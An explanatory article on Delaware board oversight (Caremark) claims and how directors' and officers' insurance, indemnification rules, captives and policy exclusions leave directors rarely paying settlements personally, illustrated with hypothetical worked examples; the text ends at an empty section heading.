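# Directors' and officers' insurance and the weak personal deterrence of board oversight suits

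## Oversight suits and who may pay for them under Delaware law

Directors' and officers' insurance (D&O insurance) is liability insurance that a company buys for its directors, its officers and usually itself. It pays for lawyers, settlements and some judgments when someone sues the directors or officers over how they ran the company. One such suit is the oversight claim, also called a Caremark claim after a 1996 case. Shareholders bring it after a corporate disaster, alleging that the directors, in bad faith, failed to set up or heed a system for monitoring the company's central risks. Most of the law on these claims comes from Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated.

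Directors who settle oversight claims usually pay nothing themselves, even though bad faith is among the worst findings a court can make against a director and removes most of the protection that company law normally gives. In *Yes, but . . . Part 3*, a guide for boards, the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer counts one case in which independent directors paid personally in a suit for breach of their duties to the company, and says it was 45 years ago. The broker also warns that very large settlements have multiplied in the past ten years and that companies are not allowed to pay them for their directors. A broker has an interest in advertising how well insurance works, so its count deserves some caution. The main reason directors so rarely pay, however, is in the Delaware statute.

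### Who sues, and for whom

Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In their law review article *Caremark's Butterfly Effect*, Angela Aneiros and Karen Woody point out that the plaintiffs in the oversight suit that followed were shareholders, not the victims' families. The shareholders sued on behalf of Boeing rather than for their own losses, alleging that its directors had injured the company, and the case later settled. This was a derivative suit, in which shareholders bring the company's own claim and any recovery goes to the company.

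The derivative suit exists because the board normally decides whether the company sues anyone, and a board will rarely sue itself. Before shareholders can take over the claim, Delaware requires them either to ask the board to sue and show that it wrongfully refused, or to plead detailed facts showing that the directors could not have considered the request impartially. Plaintiffs in oversight cases nearly always try the second route, arguing that the directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. The legal standard for liability therefore matters long before trial. If the pleaded facts make liability unlikely, the board keeps control of the claim and the suit ends.

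### The oversight claim from Caremark to McDonald's

In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to run a "system of espionage" against their employees. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) narrowed that holding. Prosecutors had charged Caremark, a health care company, with paying doctors for referring patients. The company paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements, and shareholders wanted the directors to cover the loss.

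In deciding whether to approve the Caremark settlement, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must attempt in good faith to assure themselves that an adequate information and reporting system exists. But he set a very high standard for liability. Only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would meet it, and he thought the theory was possibly the hardest in corporation law for a plaintiff to win on. He argued that the high standard made qualified people more willing to serve on boards while still pushing them to do the job in good faith. The Caremark plaintiffs fell far short of that standard. Their settlement gave the company a new compliance committee, regular reports to the board and promises about payments to doctors. The directors paid no money, and the plaintiffs' lawyers received $816,000 in fees and $53,000 in expenses.

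Allen treated oversight as part of the duty of care, the duty to be informed and attentive. A clause in Caremark's charter already removed its directors' liability for damages as far as the law allowed, and the defendants argued that it was enough to defeat the suit. If failing to monitor is only a form of carelessness, such a clause defeats nearly every oversight claim for damages.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court made oversight part of the duty of loyalty. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions, some connected with a Ponzi scheme. The court held that directors can be liable if they utterly failed to put any reporting system or controls in place, or if they had a system and consciously failed to monitor it. In either case, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing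 their duty. A director who knowingly neglects a duty acts in bad faith, which is disloyal even if the director had no money at stake.

The shareholders in *Stone* lost. A consultant's report, which their own complaint relied on, described a compliance department of nineteen people and a board committee that reviewed the programme every quarter. The controls had failed, but the board had plainly tried to oversee compliance. *Stone* confirmed how much a plaintiff must prove, but it also meant that the charter's limit on directors' liability would not block a plaintiff who proved it.

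For years, hardly any oversight suits succeeded. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed over a listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest American ice cream makers. After the outbreak in early 2015, the company recalled everything it sold, closed all its plants for a time and laid off more than a third of its workers. Ice cream was its only product, so food safety was about as central a risk as a company can have. Blue Bell had some food safety programmes and nominally complied with federal rules. But the board had no food safety committee, no full-board process for dealing with the subject and no routine for receiving safety reports, as Jackson Walker's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds Directors’ Fiduciary Duties Require Monitoring Mission-Critical Risks* recounts. Managers decided for themselves whether to mention food safety to the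 board. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) highlights the court's statement that directors must make a good faith effort, "i.e., try", to set up reasonable monitoring.

Aneiros and Woody count a handful of prominent oversight claims that survived a motion to dismiss from 2019 onward, most of them involving rather egregious facts. Surviving the motion means only that the allegations, if true, would support liability, but that is when a case acquires serious settlement value.

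The most recent extension concerns officers, the executives who run the company day to day. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), shareholders accused the fast-food company's head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers owe a duty of oversight too, mainly within their own areas of responsibility, and that liability again requires bad faith. The claim against Fairhurst passed that test in January, but the plaintiffs had never asked the board to sue him. The court soon dismissed the claim in its *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* because they had no right to bring it themselves. On March 1 it also dismissed the claims against the directors, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court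 Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports.

### Three protections and where each one stops

Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets a company's charter exculpate directors, which means removing or limiting their liability in damages to the company or its shareholders for breach of duty. Exculpation and insurance have been partial substitutes since Delaware's legislators added the section in 1986. In their synopsis, which survives in The Lipton Archive's *Directors and Officers Liabilities and Indemnification* (1986), the drafters presented the section as a response to changes in the market for directors' insurance, which had become a fairly standard condition of taking a board seat.

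A Delaware company's charter may, but need not, include a clause that protects directors from personal liability to the company and its shareholders for what is, in effect, carelessness. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, acts not in good faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law, improper personal benefits or unlawful dividends. It also does not apply to conduct that predates it or to claims by customers, regulators or other outsiders. A charter may now protect officers as well, but not in derivative suits, so shareholders suing on the company's behalf can still hold an officer liable for gross negligence.

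**Indemnification** is the company's payment of its directors' legal costs, settlements or judgments. The rules in section 145 of the Delaware Code depend on who is suing. In suits by outsiders, subsection (a) lets the company pay expenses, judgments, fines and settlements if the director acted in good faith and in a way he or she reasonably believed to be in the company's interests, or at least not opposed to them.

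Subsection (b) covers suits by the company and derivative suits, which are brought on its behalf. It has much the same good-faith test as subsection (a), but it lets the company pay only the expenses of defending or settling the case, including lawyers' fees. If a court finds the director liable to the company, the company may pay those expenses only with that court's approval.

The word "settlement" in subsection (b) has caused some confusion. Subsection (a) lists "expenses" and "amounts paid in settlement" separately, which shows that a lawyer's bill for negotiating a settlement is an expense, distinct from the settlement sum. INSIGHTS's *Risky Business* (2017), an article for practitioners, says a company may cover settlement costs in an oversight case so long as no court has made a final finding of liability. That fits the text if it means the fees, but is hard to reconcile with subsection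 (b) if it means the sum paid to the company. Both Woodruff Sawyer and Aneiros and Woody take the stricter view.

An estimate of a director's exposure should assume that the company cannot pay a derivative settlement. Subsection (f) lets directors hold other indemnification rights under a bylaw or contract, which could be read to permit such payments. But that reading would leave the narrower list in subsection (b) with almost no effect, because companies routinely promise their directors as much indemnification as the law permits.

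Section 145(g) allows a company to buy insurance for its directors and officers against any liability they incur in that role, "whether or not the corporation would have the power to indemnify" them for it. The company may therefore pay premiums for insurance that covers sums it is forbidden to cover itself. Since 2022 the subsection has also expressly allowed cover, on certain conditions, from a captive, which is an insurance company owned by the business it insures. The statute does not require companies to buy insurance, so a company may have too little or none, and a policy may exclude the conduct at issue.

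### Why the insurer is the only payer left

An oversight claim survives a motion to dismiss only if the plaintiffs have pleaded facts from which a court could infer bad faith. Under *Stone*, acting in bad faith is a breach of loyalty, so the exculpation clause does not apply. Because the suit is derivative, subsection (b) governs, and the company may pay legal expenses but not a settlement or judgment. Subsection (g) permits insurance for this kind of liability. Any money the company receives from the case must therefore come from an insurer or the directors.

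The rules for legal costs are separate and much more lenient. The company may advance these costs to a current director during the case if the director undertakes to repay any money he or she was not entitled to. A director who wins "on the merits or otherwise" has a right to reimbursement, and "or otherwise" covers the many oversight suits that fail on procedural grounds. A settlement involves no finding of bad faith, so someone must decide whether the director met the standard of conduct. Directors who are not parties to the suit, or a committee of them, can make that decision. If the plaintiffs have sued the whole board, the decision goes to independent lawyers or to the shareholders.

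| Cost to the director | Suit by an outsider | Derivative suit | May insurance cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal costs while the case runs | Company may advance them | Company may advance them | Yes |
| Legal costs after a successful defence | Company must pay | Company must pay | Yes |
| Legal costs after a finding of liability | Company may pay if the director acted in good faith | Company may pay only with the court's approval | Yes, subject to the policy |
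| Settlement | Company may pay if the director acted in good faith | Company may not pay | Yes |
| Judgment | Company may pay if the director acted in good faith | Company may not pay | Yes, subject to the policy |

The ban on paying settlements prevents a company from funding a payment to itself. If directors agreed to pay their company $60 million and the company could indemnify them, it would hand the same money back and end up poorer than before, because it would also have paid lawyers. When an outsider sues, the company's money goes to the person who was hurt. Legal costs also leave the company, since they go to the lawyers, and directors who face a groundless suit have a fair claim to a defence.

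Insurance only partly avoids the problem of a company funding its own recovery. The insurer provides the money, but the company paid the premiums, so its shareholders bore part of the cost in advance.

These rules also push both sides towards settling. A director who loses at trial faces a judgment that the company is not allowed to pay, and may have to return the legal fees already advanced. The insurer can also use the finding of misconduct to argue against coverage. Settling avoids that finding, which gives plaintiffs a reason to settle too, since a finding of deliberate wrongdoing could prevent them from collecting the insurance money.

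### Deterrence and compensation

An oversight suit might do two useful things. It might compensate the company for its loss, and it might deter directors from neglecting their duties in the first place. Deterrence here means the expected cost that a director bears personally. Some of that cost may be reputation, time or lost board seats, but the statutory rules above concern money, and the money part fits in one line:

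*expected personal payment = probability of the outcome × (settlement or judgment + legal costs − what the company pays − what insurers pay)*

Compensation is simply what the company receives, whoever pays it.

A hypothetical example shows how much a company's compensation can differ from what its directors expect to pay. Suppose a board of ten faces a 5% chance of an oversight suit that settles for $60 million, with $10 million in legal costs, which the company covers. If insurers pay the full $60 million, the company is compensated in full and each director's expected payment is zero. If insurance covers only $45 million and the directors split the rest equally, each owes $1.5 million, and the expected cost per director is $75,000. Even that figure assumes that the plaintiffs insist on payment from the directors themselves, when they could settle for the $45 million from insurers.

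## How to read the insurance programme and work out what is left of it

Only insurers or the directors themselves can fund an oversight settlement, so a director's exposure depends on how much cover remains when the case settles. That can be far less than the company bought, because the company draws on most of the same insurance for its own losses.

### Three kinds of cover in one policy

A typical policy for a public company combines three kinds of cover, called Sides. Side A pays directors and officers directly when the company does not indemnify them, because the law forbids it or the company has no money. Side B reimburses the company when it does indemnify them. Side C covers the company's own liability, usually for securities claims, in which investors allege that the company misled them.

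Side C is broader for private companies. According to Aon's *Directors & Officers Liability Insurance* (2025), a broker's guide for boards, Side C covers every claim against the company that the policy does not exclude. A lawsuit by a customer or supplier can therefore use up cover that the directors were counting on.

Under Sides B and C, the company must bear a fixed amount of loss, called the retention, before the insurer pays anything. *Red Flags Everywhere* (2026), a series for directors by the law firm MoFo, says retentions range from modest amounts to several million dollars. Side A usually has no retention, so the insurer pays from the first dollar.

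A company could try to avoid the retention by refusing to indemnify its directors and leaving them to claim under Side A. To prevent this, insurers' policies typically treat the company as obliged to indemnify its directors wherever the law allows it to (Baker and Griffith, *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk*, 2007).

A single derivative suit can therefore involve two Sides. The company may pay to defend its directors, so their legal bills fall under Side B and the retention applies. Delaware law bars it from paying the settlement, so the settlement falls under Side A. Chubb's *Sample Side A Claim Payments* (2020), an insurer's brochure, lists payments of $25 million and $27 million towards such settlements. The $27 million went towards settling a suit over an energy merger, after which the directors had immediately removed the combined company's chief executive. In another of Chubb's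 cases, the proceeds of the derivative settlement were to fund the settlement of a related securities class action, so cover for individuals was used for a bill that would normally fall under Side C.

### Which year's policy pays, and how much it can pay

Insurers almost always sell this cover on a claims-made basis, which means the policy that applies is the one in force when the claim is made. The date of the alleged misconduct usually does not matter. A director who leaves the board in 2026 and is sued in 2029 therefore depends on whatever cover the company bought for 2029.

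This is a problem when someone buys the company, since the new owner may let the cover lapse. Companies usually deal with it by buying "tail" cover, which gives directors more time to report claims about pre-sale conduct. Skadden's *Insurance Considerations for Directors and Officers of Delaware Entities* (2021) gives the typical length as six years. The tail normally keeps the limits in place at the sale, so if earlier claims have reduced them, the remainder has to last all six years unless the company buys more.

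The limit is usually an aggregate, meaning the most the insurers will pay for all claims in the policy period under all three Sides together. Suits over a single disaster tend to fall on one year's policy. Skadden notes that later policies may exclude claims that arise from the same facts as earlier litigation, and generally exclude claims already reported under another policy.

Directors and their company often need the insurance money at the same time. Woodruff Sawyer's *Large Derivative Suit Settlements and Your Side A D&O Insurance* estimates that about two-thirds of securities class actions have a derivative suit alongside them, while Aon puts the figure at about half. Most of those derivative suits settle for small sums, but a director whose suit does not will be competing with the company for the insurance that is left.

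### The tower and its size

Large companies spread their cover across several insurers in a tower. The primary insurer might pay the first $10 million of loss and a second insurer the next $10 million, with each further layer paying once the one below has run out. Anyone assessing a tower needs the insurers' names as well as the total, because a problem in one layer can delay payment from those above it. Insurers also enter and leave the market. Woodruff Sawyer's *D&O Looking Ahead to 2026* (2025) reports that two insurers specialising in the upper layers had left the public company market that year.

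Reliable figures on limits are scarce because companies generally do not publish them. The *2026 Directors & Officers Benchmarking Report*, which the broker Baldwin Group produced with Nasdaq and updated in May 2026, covers more than 250 public companies. Their total limits averaged $66 million, with a median of $35 million. A year earlier, the average was $33 million and the median $25 million. Baldwin attributes the rise to a greater number of large companies in the survey, so the increase does not show that the typical board bought more cover.

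For the largest companies, the evidence is older or anecdotal. Baker and Griffith, drawing on a 2005 survey, put typical limits at large companies above $100 million. The law firm Hunton, in *D&O Insurance and Executive Protection*, describes acting for a Fortune 250 energy company in a dispute over a $300 million tower. A programme of several hundred million dollars is realistic for a very large company, but a reader would need to see the policies to know whether a particular company has one.

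Securities settlements can use up much of a programme's limit. Gallagher's *D&O Databox 2026 Mid-Year Report* (2026) counts 48 settlements in the first half of 2026, with an average of $44 million and a median of $15 million. About a quarter were for $41 million or more, which would exhaust the median programme in Baldwin's survey even without defence costs. The comparison is rough, because companies that pay large settlements tend to be larger and carry more insurance.

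### How defence costs reduce the limit

Directors' insurers normally pay legal fees out of the policy limit, so every dollar spent on defence leaves a dollar less for a settlement. Car insurers, by contrast, generally pay for a driver's lawyer on top of the limit. At an industry conference that Baker and Griffith attended, lawyers and claims managers disagreed about how large defence costs were but accepted that they came to at least 25% of a typical class action settlement. One claims manager said that 50% or even 100% was increasingly common.

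Those estimates are informal and nearly twenty years old, but legal fees have not fallen since. One underwriter in Woodruff Sawyer's 2025 survey complained of defence lawyers charging almost $3,000 an hour. Costs rise further when directors want separate lawyers, as they may if their accounts of events conflict. In the very largest cases, such as Enron, defence costs passed $100 million (PropertyCasualty360, *Escalating D&O Defense Costs Fuel Disputes Between Carriers, Insureds*, 2010), enough to threaten most or all of a typical tower.

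The calculation for a director is simple once the figures are available:

*cover left for a derivative settlement = shared limit − everything insurers have paid under Sides A, B and C, including defence costs + unused separate Side A cover*

The company's spending within its retention does not normally reduce the limit. The last term in the formula refers to a separate policy, which many large companies buy because the shared limit is easy to use up.

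### Separate Side A policies

A Side A difference-in-conditions policy covers only individuals, not the company's own losses, so a securities settlement by the company does not reduce it. The "difference in conditions" is that it has fewer exclusions than the shared policies.

The Side A policy normally sits above the tower and pays last, but it can "drop down" and pay earlier, usually when an insurer lower in the tower is insolvent or refuses to pay, or when the company cannot or will not indemnify its directors. If a derivative settlement reaches a $25 million layer whose insurer has failed, the insurers above may argue that they owe nothing until someone has paid the missing $25 million. The Side A insurer can fill that gap for the directors, but the money comes out of its own limit, so the directors still have $25 million less cover.

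Delaware's bar on indemnifying derivative settlements accounts for much of the demand for these policies. Nevada law gives companies more freedom to indemnify, so Woodruff Sawyer expects those that move there to want less of this cover. An early survey by the broker Willis found that 55% to 60% of Fortune 100 companies bought some form of dedicated Side A cover (Insurance Journal, 2004). The average amount across the Fortune 1000 companies surveyed was $57 million.

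The broker Marsh now offers up to $150 million of cover through a single Side A product, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Marsh has also changed its terms so that the full limit is available for each claim, whereas a normal policy has one limit for all the year's claims. Such terms were typically available only to small and medium-sized companies with no exposure to litigious countries such as the United States. The new terms would help a director whose colleagues had already drawn on the policy for an unrelated suit.

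Insurers know that Side A cover exposes them to derivative suits. When Woodruff Sawyer asked underwriters in 2025 whether derivative suits or bankruptcies worried them more in pricing that cover, 77% chose derivative suits. Several explained that they can usually see a bankruptcy coming, whereas a derivative suit can hit a healthy company.

### A worked example with $300 million of insurance

A hypothetical company has $250 million of shared cover and a separate $50 million Side A policy. After a disaster, investors bring a securities class action and other shareholders bring an oversight claim. The class action settles for $150 million. Defence costs across both cases come to $40 million after the company has met its retention.

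If the insurers pay those sums first, $60 million of shared cover remains. With the $50 million of Side A cover, the directors have $110 million. An oversight settlement of $180 million would leave them $70 million short, or $7 million each on a board of ten.

The order of payment can change that result. Many policies contain a priority-of-payments clause, which requires the insurers to pay Side A losses before the company's losses. Suppose the class action and the oversight claim settle at the same time, after the insurers have paid the $40 million in defence costs and $210 million of shared cover remains. The insurers pay the $180 million oversight settlement first, which leaves $30 million for the class action, and the company must pay the other $120 million. The directors pay nothing, and their $50 million Side A policy is untouched.

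The clause helps directors only if there is money left, because it generally does not let them recover what the insurers have already paid for the company. The timing of the two settlements therefore matters a great deal, and either can come first. Goldman Sachs's derivative suit over the looting of a Malaysian state fund settled for $79.5 million in 2022, while Gallagher lists a $500 million settlement of the related securities class action for 2026.

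Directors who expect a large oversight settlement can also try to preserve the shared cover for it. Woodruff Sawyer suggests that they ask the insurers to hold the money back while the company pays defence bills and other settlements itself. In the example, the company would need to keep $130 million of shared cover in reserve. The insurers would pay the other $120 million towards the class action and defence costs, and the company would pay the remaining $70 million of those costs. The reserved $130 million and the $50 million of Side A cover would then pay the oversight settlement in full.

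The broker warns that this strategy has traps and needs specialist advice. It also creates a conflict of interest, because directors who influence how the company uses its insurance would be saving the cover for themselves at the shareholders' expense.

| What happens ($ million) | Insurers pay | Company pays | Directors pay | Oversight settlement less what the company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
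| Class action paid first, oversight claim settles for 180 | 300 | 0 | 70 | 180 |
| Oversight settlement of 180 paid first | 250 | 120 | 0 | 60 |
| Company reserves 130 of shared cover, oversight claim settles for 180 | 300 | 70 | 0 | 110 |
| Class action paid first, oversight claim settles for 110 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 110 |

The last two rows leave the company with the same amount, even though one settlement is $70 million larger than the other. The insurers will pay at most $300 million, and $190 million of that goes to the class action and the lawyers, so at most $110 million of insurance money can reach the company. Any settlement money beyond that must come from the directors themselves or from the company, which gets its own money back. The headline figure for an oversight settlement can therefore be a poor guide to what shareholders gained.

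This also helps explain why plaintiffs might accept $110 million when they think the claim is worth $180 million. Suppose that the plaintiffs have an even chance of winning at trial, and that defence costs would use up another $20 million of cover, leaving $90 million. Going to trial would be worth more on average than a certain $110 million only if a win brought in over $220 million. The directors would have to pay more than $130 million of that personally, or more than $13 million each. This assumes that the insurers would still pay after a court had found bad faith, and they might well contest it.

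The directors have at least as much reason to settle, because the company cannot pay a judgment for them. Baker and Griffith report that nearly all shareholder litigation settles within the insurance limits. That fits the incentives in this example, but it also reflects the many cases that were never worth more than the limits.

### When the company is insolvent

An insolvent company can no longer advance legal fees or reimburse directors who win, so costs that Side B would have covered fall under Side A. It also cannot pay its own bills to leave the shared cover for the directors. PropertyCasualty360's *Rising Claim Severity and Insolvency-Driven Litigation* (2026) describes a surge in insolvency-related and derivative suits, even though federal securities class action filings fell 11% in 2025.

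An oversight claim belongs to the company, so in bankruptcy a trustee can take it over and sue on behalf of the estate. The trustee does not need to show that the board was unfit to consider the claim, a requirement that defeats many derivative suits. Any recovery goes to the estate, mainly for the benefit of creditors. Some policies exclude claims by the company against its own directors, so an exception for trustees is important.

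Creditors may also argue over the insurance itself. A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, a court-enforced freeze on the company's assets, which may extend to the shared policies because they cover the company as well as its directors. Aon recommends clauses in which the parties agree to waive the stay or ask the court to lift it, and a statement that the policy is meant to benefit the directors and officers. A priority-of-payments clause helps because it requires the directors' losses to be paid before the company's. Aon also advises checking that a bankruptcy filing does not end cover for what directors do afterwards, since many stay on to run the company through the proceedings.

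A separate Side A policy avoids most of this argument because the company has no claim on it. Suppose the company in the example goes bankrupt after the class action has settled, with $60 million of shared cover and $50 million of Side A cover left. If a dispute with creditors ties up the shared cover, the directors have only the $50 million at first, and they have to pay their lawyers from it. If the lawyers cost $15 million, the directors have $35 million left for a settlement, or $95 million if the court later releases the shared cover. Even with the shared cover released, a trustee who held out for $180 million would be asking them for $85 million of their own money.

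### Captives after 2022

A company with plenty of cash can also protect its directors by insuring them through its own captive insurer. Until 2022 it was unclear whether this worked for derivative settlements in Delaware. Cooley's *Delaware Expands Use of Directors and Officers Captive Insurance* (2022) explains that a court might have treated a captive's payment as indemnification by the company. Companies with captives therefore generally assumed they still needed Side A cover from an outside insurer.

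Delaware removed the doubt by amending section 145(g). The synopsis to the Delaware State Senate's *Senate Bill No. 203* (2021) states that a captive can pay settlements and judgments in derivative suits, including those on oversight claims if there was no finding that the directors had knowingly caused the company to break the law. A company may run the cover through an outside insurer that passes the risk to the captive, an arrangement called fronting.

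The Delaware Code requires a captive insurer's policy to exclude losses from illegal personal profit, deliberate crime or fraud, and knowing violations of law. But the exclusion applies only after the underlying case ends in a ruling that can no longer be appealed, and one director's misconduct does not remove coverage for the others. Since a settlement normally comes before any such ruling, the drafters acknowledged that a captive could pay to settle a suit alleging the same conduct that its policy must exclude.

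Current directors and officers cannot approve the captive's payment of claims against themselves. An independent claims administrator must decide, or those who could approve indemnification, such as directors who are not parties to the suit. If shareholders are entitled to notice of a derivative settlement, the company must disclose in the notice that the captive is to contribute. This gives shareholders and the court a chance to object, but the statute does not require the court to make a specific finding about the payment.

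In the $300 million example, suppose the company had also put $70 million into a captive to cover its directors. The outside insurers would pay $110 million of the oversight settlement and the captive would pay the remaining $70 million. The company would receive $180 million, but $70 million of that would be its own capital. It would be no better off than if the case had settled for $110 million, and the directors would pay nothing. Section 145(b) would have barred the company from paying the same $70 million for its directors directly. The captive avoids that bar, but is subject to the exclusions, the independent decision and the notice to shareholders.

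A captive also takes a lot of capital. Woodruff Sawyer's *Delaware Legislature Blesses Captive* (2022) notes that claims against directors are unpredictable and can be very large, so funding a captive is likely to be more burdensome than paying premiums, even when insurance is expensive. The firm's guide for 2026 recommends captives only for a small group of companies with unusually high risks or a need for more cover than the market reliably offers. It names generative AI companies among those that have found insurance harder to buy.

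The broker suggests that such companies start by buying only Side A cover from ordinary insurers and bearing their own losses. In the example, the company would then pay the $190 million for the class action and defence costs itself. But $120 million of Side A cover would protect the directors slightly better than the original $300 million programme, which had only $110 million left when they needed it.

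## How to tell whether a claim is excluded

An insurer with money left in its layer can still refuse to pay, usually by relying on an exclusion. Directors' policies start with very broad coverage. The policy in the Delaware Supreme Court's *RSUI Indemnity Co. v. Murdock* (2021), for example, covered any actual or alleged breach of duty, neglect or omission by a director acting in that role, which is broad enough to include an oversight claim. Once a claim falls within the coverage, the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. Delaware judges read exclusions narrowly and interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer that drafted it, but they enforce exclusions that are clear.

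A clause can work as an exclusion without being labelled as one. In *Big V Capital LLC v. Great American Insurance Company* (2026), the insurer relied on a paragraph about retentions. The Delaware Superior Court treated this as an attempt to exclude, because the insurer was using the paragraph to take away cover that would otherwise exist. Checking whether a claim is excluded therefore means reading the policy's definitions and conditions as well as its list of exclusions.

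### Conduct exclusions

Directors' policies normally exclude deliberate wrongdoing. Dole Food's policy in *Murdock* excluded claims arising from illegal profit, wilful violations of a statute or regulation, and deliberate crime or fraud. But the exclusion applied only after "a final and non-appealable adjudication adverse to such Insured in the underlying action", a condition whose terms almost all favour directors.

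David Murdock, Dole's chief executive, owned about 40% of the company and bought the rest in 2013. After a nine-day trial, the Court of Chancery found that he and Dole's president, Michael Carter, had committed fraud and breached their duty of loyalty. The defendants settled for the full $148 million in damages before the court entered a final judgment. Shareholders who had sold shares earlier in 2013 then brought a federal securities suit based on the same findings, and Dole settled it for $74 million. RSUI, which insured $10 million above $75 million of other cover, refused to contribute to either settlement.

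The federal case had settled before any judge in it ruled on fraud. The Delaware Supreme Court held that "the underlying action" meant the case for which coverage was sought, so the findings from the Chancery trial did not trigger the exclusion. The federal settlement was large enough on its own to use up RSUI's layer, and RSUI had to pay its $10 million plus $2.3 million in interest.

That left open whether the exclusion would have applied to the first settlement. A lower court had ruled that it would not, because the trial opinion was not yet final. Directors who lose a trial and then settle can therefore rely only on that lower court's ruling. Directors who settle an oversight claim before trial are much safer from the exclusion, because they usually admit nothing and the judge who approves the settlement makes no finding of misconduct against them.

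If the exclusion omits the words "in the underlying action", an insurer could try to prove the fraud in its own lawsuit over coverage. It might not have to prove much, since the lower court in *Murdock* also ruled that the trial findings were binding in the coverage case.

### Innocent colleagues of a guilty director

The words "such Insured" mean that a finding against one director does not remove cover for the rest of the board. Lawyers call this severability. If a court finally decides that a chief executive hid safety tests from the board, only the chief executive loses cover. A policy that refers to a finding against "any Insured" could instead let the insurer refuse cover to the whole board.

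Severability protects each director's right to claim, but it does not reserve any money for them. The chief executive's legal fees come out of the same policy limit until the finding becomes final, and a long trial could use up much of it.

A single settlement may also cover people with insurance and people without it. Dole's policy required the parties to use their best efforts to agree on a fair split. RSUI wanted to pay only for the covered part, but the Delaware courts applied the "larger settlement rule". Under that rule, the insurer pays the whole settlement unless the uncovered people or claims made it larger.

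### Why bad faith is insurable

An oversight claim succeeds only if the directors acted in bad faith. Insurers cover bad faith while excluding deliberate fraud partly because bad faith includes conduct that the exclusion does not. A typical conduct exclusion applies only to deliberate fraud, breaking a statute or making an illegal profit. A director who knowingly does nothing to monitor safety acts in bad faith under *Stone v. Ritter*, but may have done none of these things.

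The exclusion applies to fraud only after a court has finally established it. Until then, the policy covers the allegation, including the cost of settling it.

The hardest case is a judgment that directors knowingly let their company break the law. An insurer would call that a wilful violation of a statute. The directors would answer that the company committed the violation and they only failed to supervise. A court reading the exclusion narrowly might agree with them, but directors can't count on that. They face this risk only if they lose at trial rather than settle.

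### When state law forbids the cover

RSUI also argued that Delaware should not allow anyone to insure against their own fraud, regardless of the policy's terms. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, largely because it read section 145 of the Delaware Code as letting a company insure bad-faith conduct that it could not indemnify. The court added that a ban would leave many injured shareholders with nobody able to pay them, and that insurers who don't want to cover fraud can exclude it in their policies.

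The court also relied on an earlier Delaware decision about punitive damages, where the reasoning was that an insured wrongdoer still faces higher premiums or may lose the insurance. That argument is weak when applied to directors' insurance, because the wrongdoer does not pay the premiums.

In California, by contrast, insurers do not have to pay for losses that the people they insure cause wilfully, under section 533 of the state's Insurance Code. California law makes this rule part of every insurance contract, as the law firm Morris James explains in its account of the *Murdock* litigation. The section does not mention a final adjudication, so directors cannot be sure of avoiding the rule by settling.

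In 2001, a California appeal court used section 533 to deny directors' cover for a suit alleging that false statements had inflated a company's share price (*Claim for Violation of California Securities Statute Is Uninsurable under D&O Policy*, 2001). There is some doubt about whether the section also bars cover for defence costs. The law firm Blank Rome's *California’s Bar on Coverage for Willful Acts under Insurance Code Section 533* says it does not stop an insurer from paying them. But in March 2025 a federal appeals court held that it did, in a suit accusing a talent agency of conspiring to steal a rival's clients and staff (*Ninth Circuit Affirms Ruling That Section 533 Bars Coverage for Defense Costs*). That decision was unpublished, which limits its weight as a precedent.

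It is hard to tell whether section 533 excludes an oversight claim. Blank Rome describes the section as aimed at people who intend to cause harm, and says that recklessness or gross negligence generally does not trigger it. Directors who ignored warnings and hoped for the best look closer to reckless. But plaintiffs in an oversight suit need to plead that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, and the more strongly they plead it, the more they help an insurer argue that the conduct was wilful.

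The choice of state law therefore matters a lot. Dole had its headquarters in California, where its directors lived and worked and where it had negotiated the policy through a local broker. The Delaware Supreme Court still applied Delaware law, because the policy insured the directors' honesty and fidelity to a Delaware corporation. It said the state of incorporation will usually determine which law governs a directors' policy.

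A Delaware company based in San Francisco has a strong position if a Delaware court hears the dispute. A California court would apply its own choice-of-law rules and might be less willing to set aside a California statute. The insurers in *Murdock* sued in Delaware, but other insurers may choose a different court.

Companies can reduce the risk when they buy the policy by asking for a clause that chooses Delaware law, or one like Dole's, which applied whichever connected state's law was most favourable to insuring the loss. The Delaware court did not need to rely on Dole's clause, so *Murdock* does not show how well it would work against section 533.

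### Claims by one insured person against another

An insured-versus-insured exclusion removes cover when one party insured under the policy sues another. It stops a company from recovering a business loss by suing its own managers with their cooperation. But the company is usually insured too, and shareholders in a derivative suit bring the company's own claim. Without an exception, the exclusion could defeat cover for every oversight claim.

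Policies therefore normally make an exception for derivative suits that shareholders bring independently, but the exception can fail if an insured person takes part. Another common exception allows claims by directors who left the board some time ago, but it may not help in a derivative suit. In 2021 a California court held that an exception for directors who had been gone for at least two years did not restore cover for a derivative suit against the company once known as Art.com, according to *Exception to Insured v. Insured Exclusion*, a note by Wiley, the law firm that represented the insurer.

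The form of the proceeding can also affect whether a claim is excluded. Wiley's *Court Analyzes “Former Director and Officer” and “Shareholder Derivative” Exceptions* describes a policy that defined a derivative suit as a civil proceeding in a court of law. A trust had brought its claims in arbitration, and the court held that this alone put them outside the exception for derivative suits.

These problems are more likely in private companies, where many shareholders are founders, employees or investors with seats on the board. A director should find out who is suing, who has helped them, and whether the policy treats an employee's report to regulators or shareholders as help. If the company takes over the claim from the shareholders, the suit may no longer be derivative and may need a different exception to be covered.

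### Related claims and earlier notices

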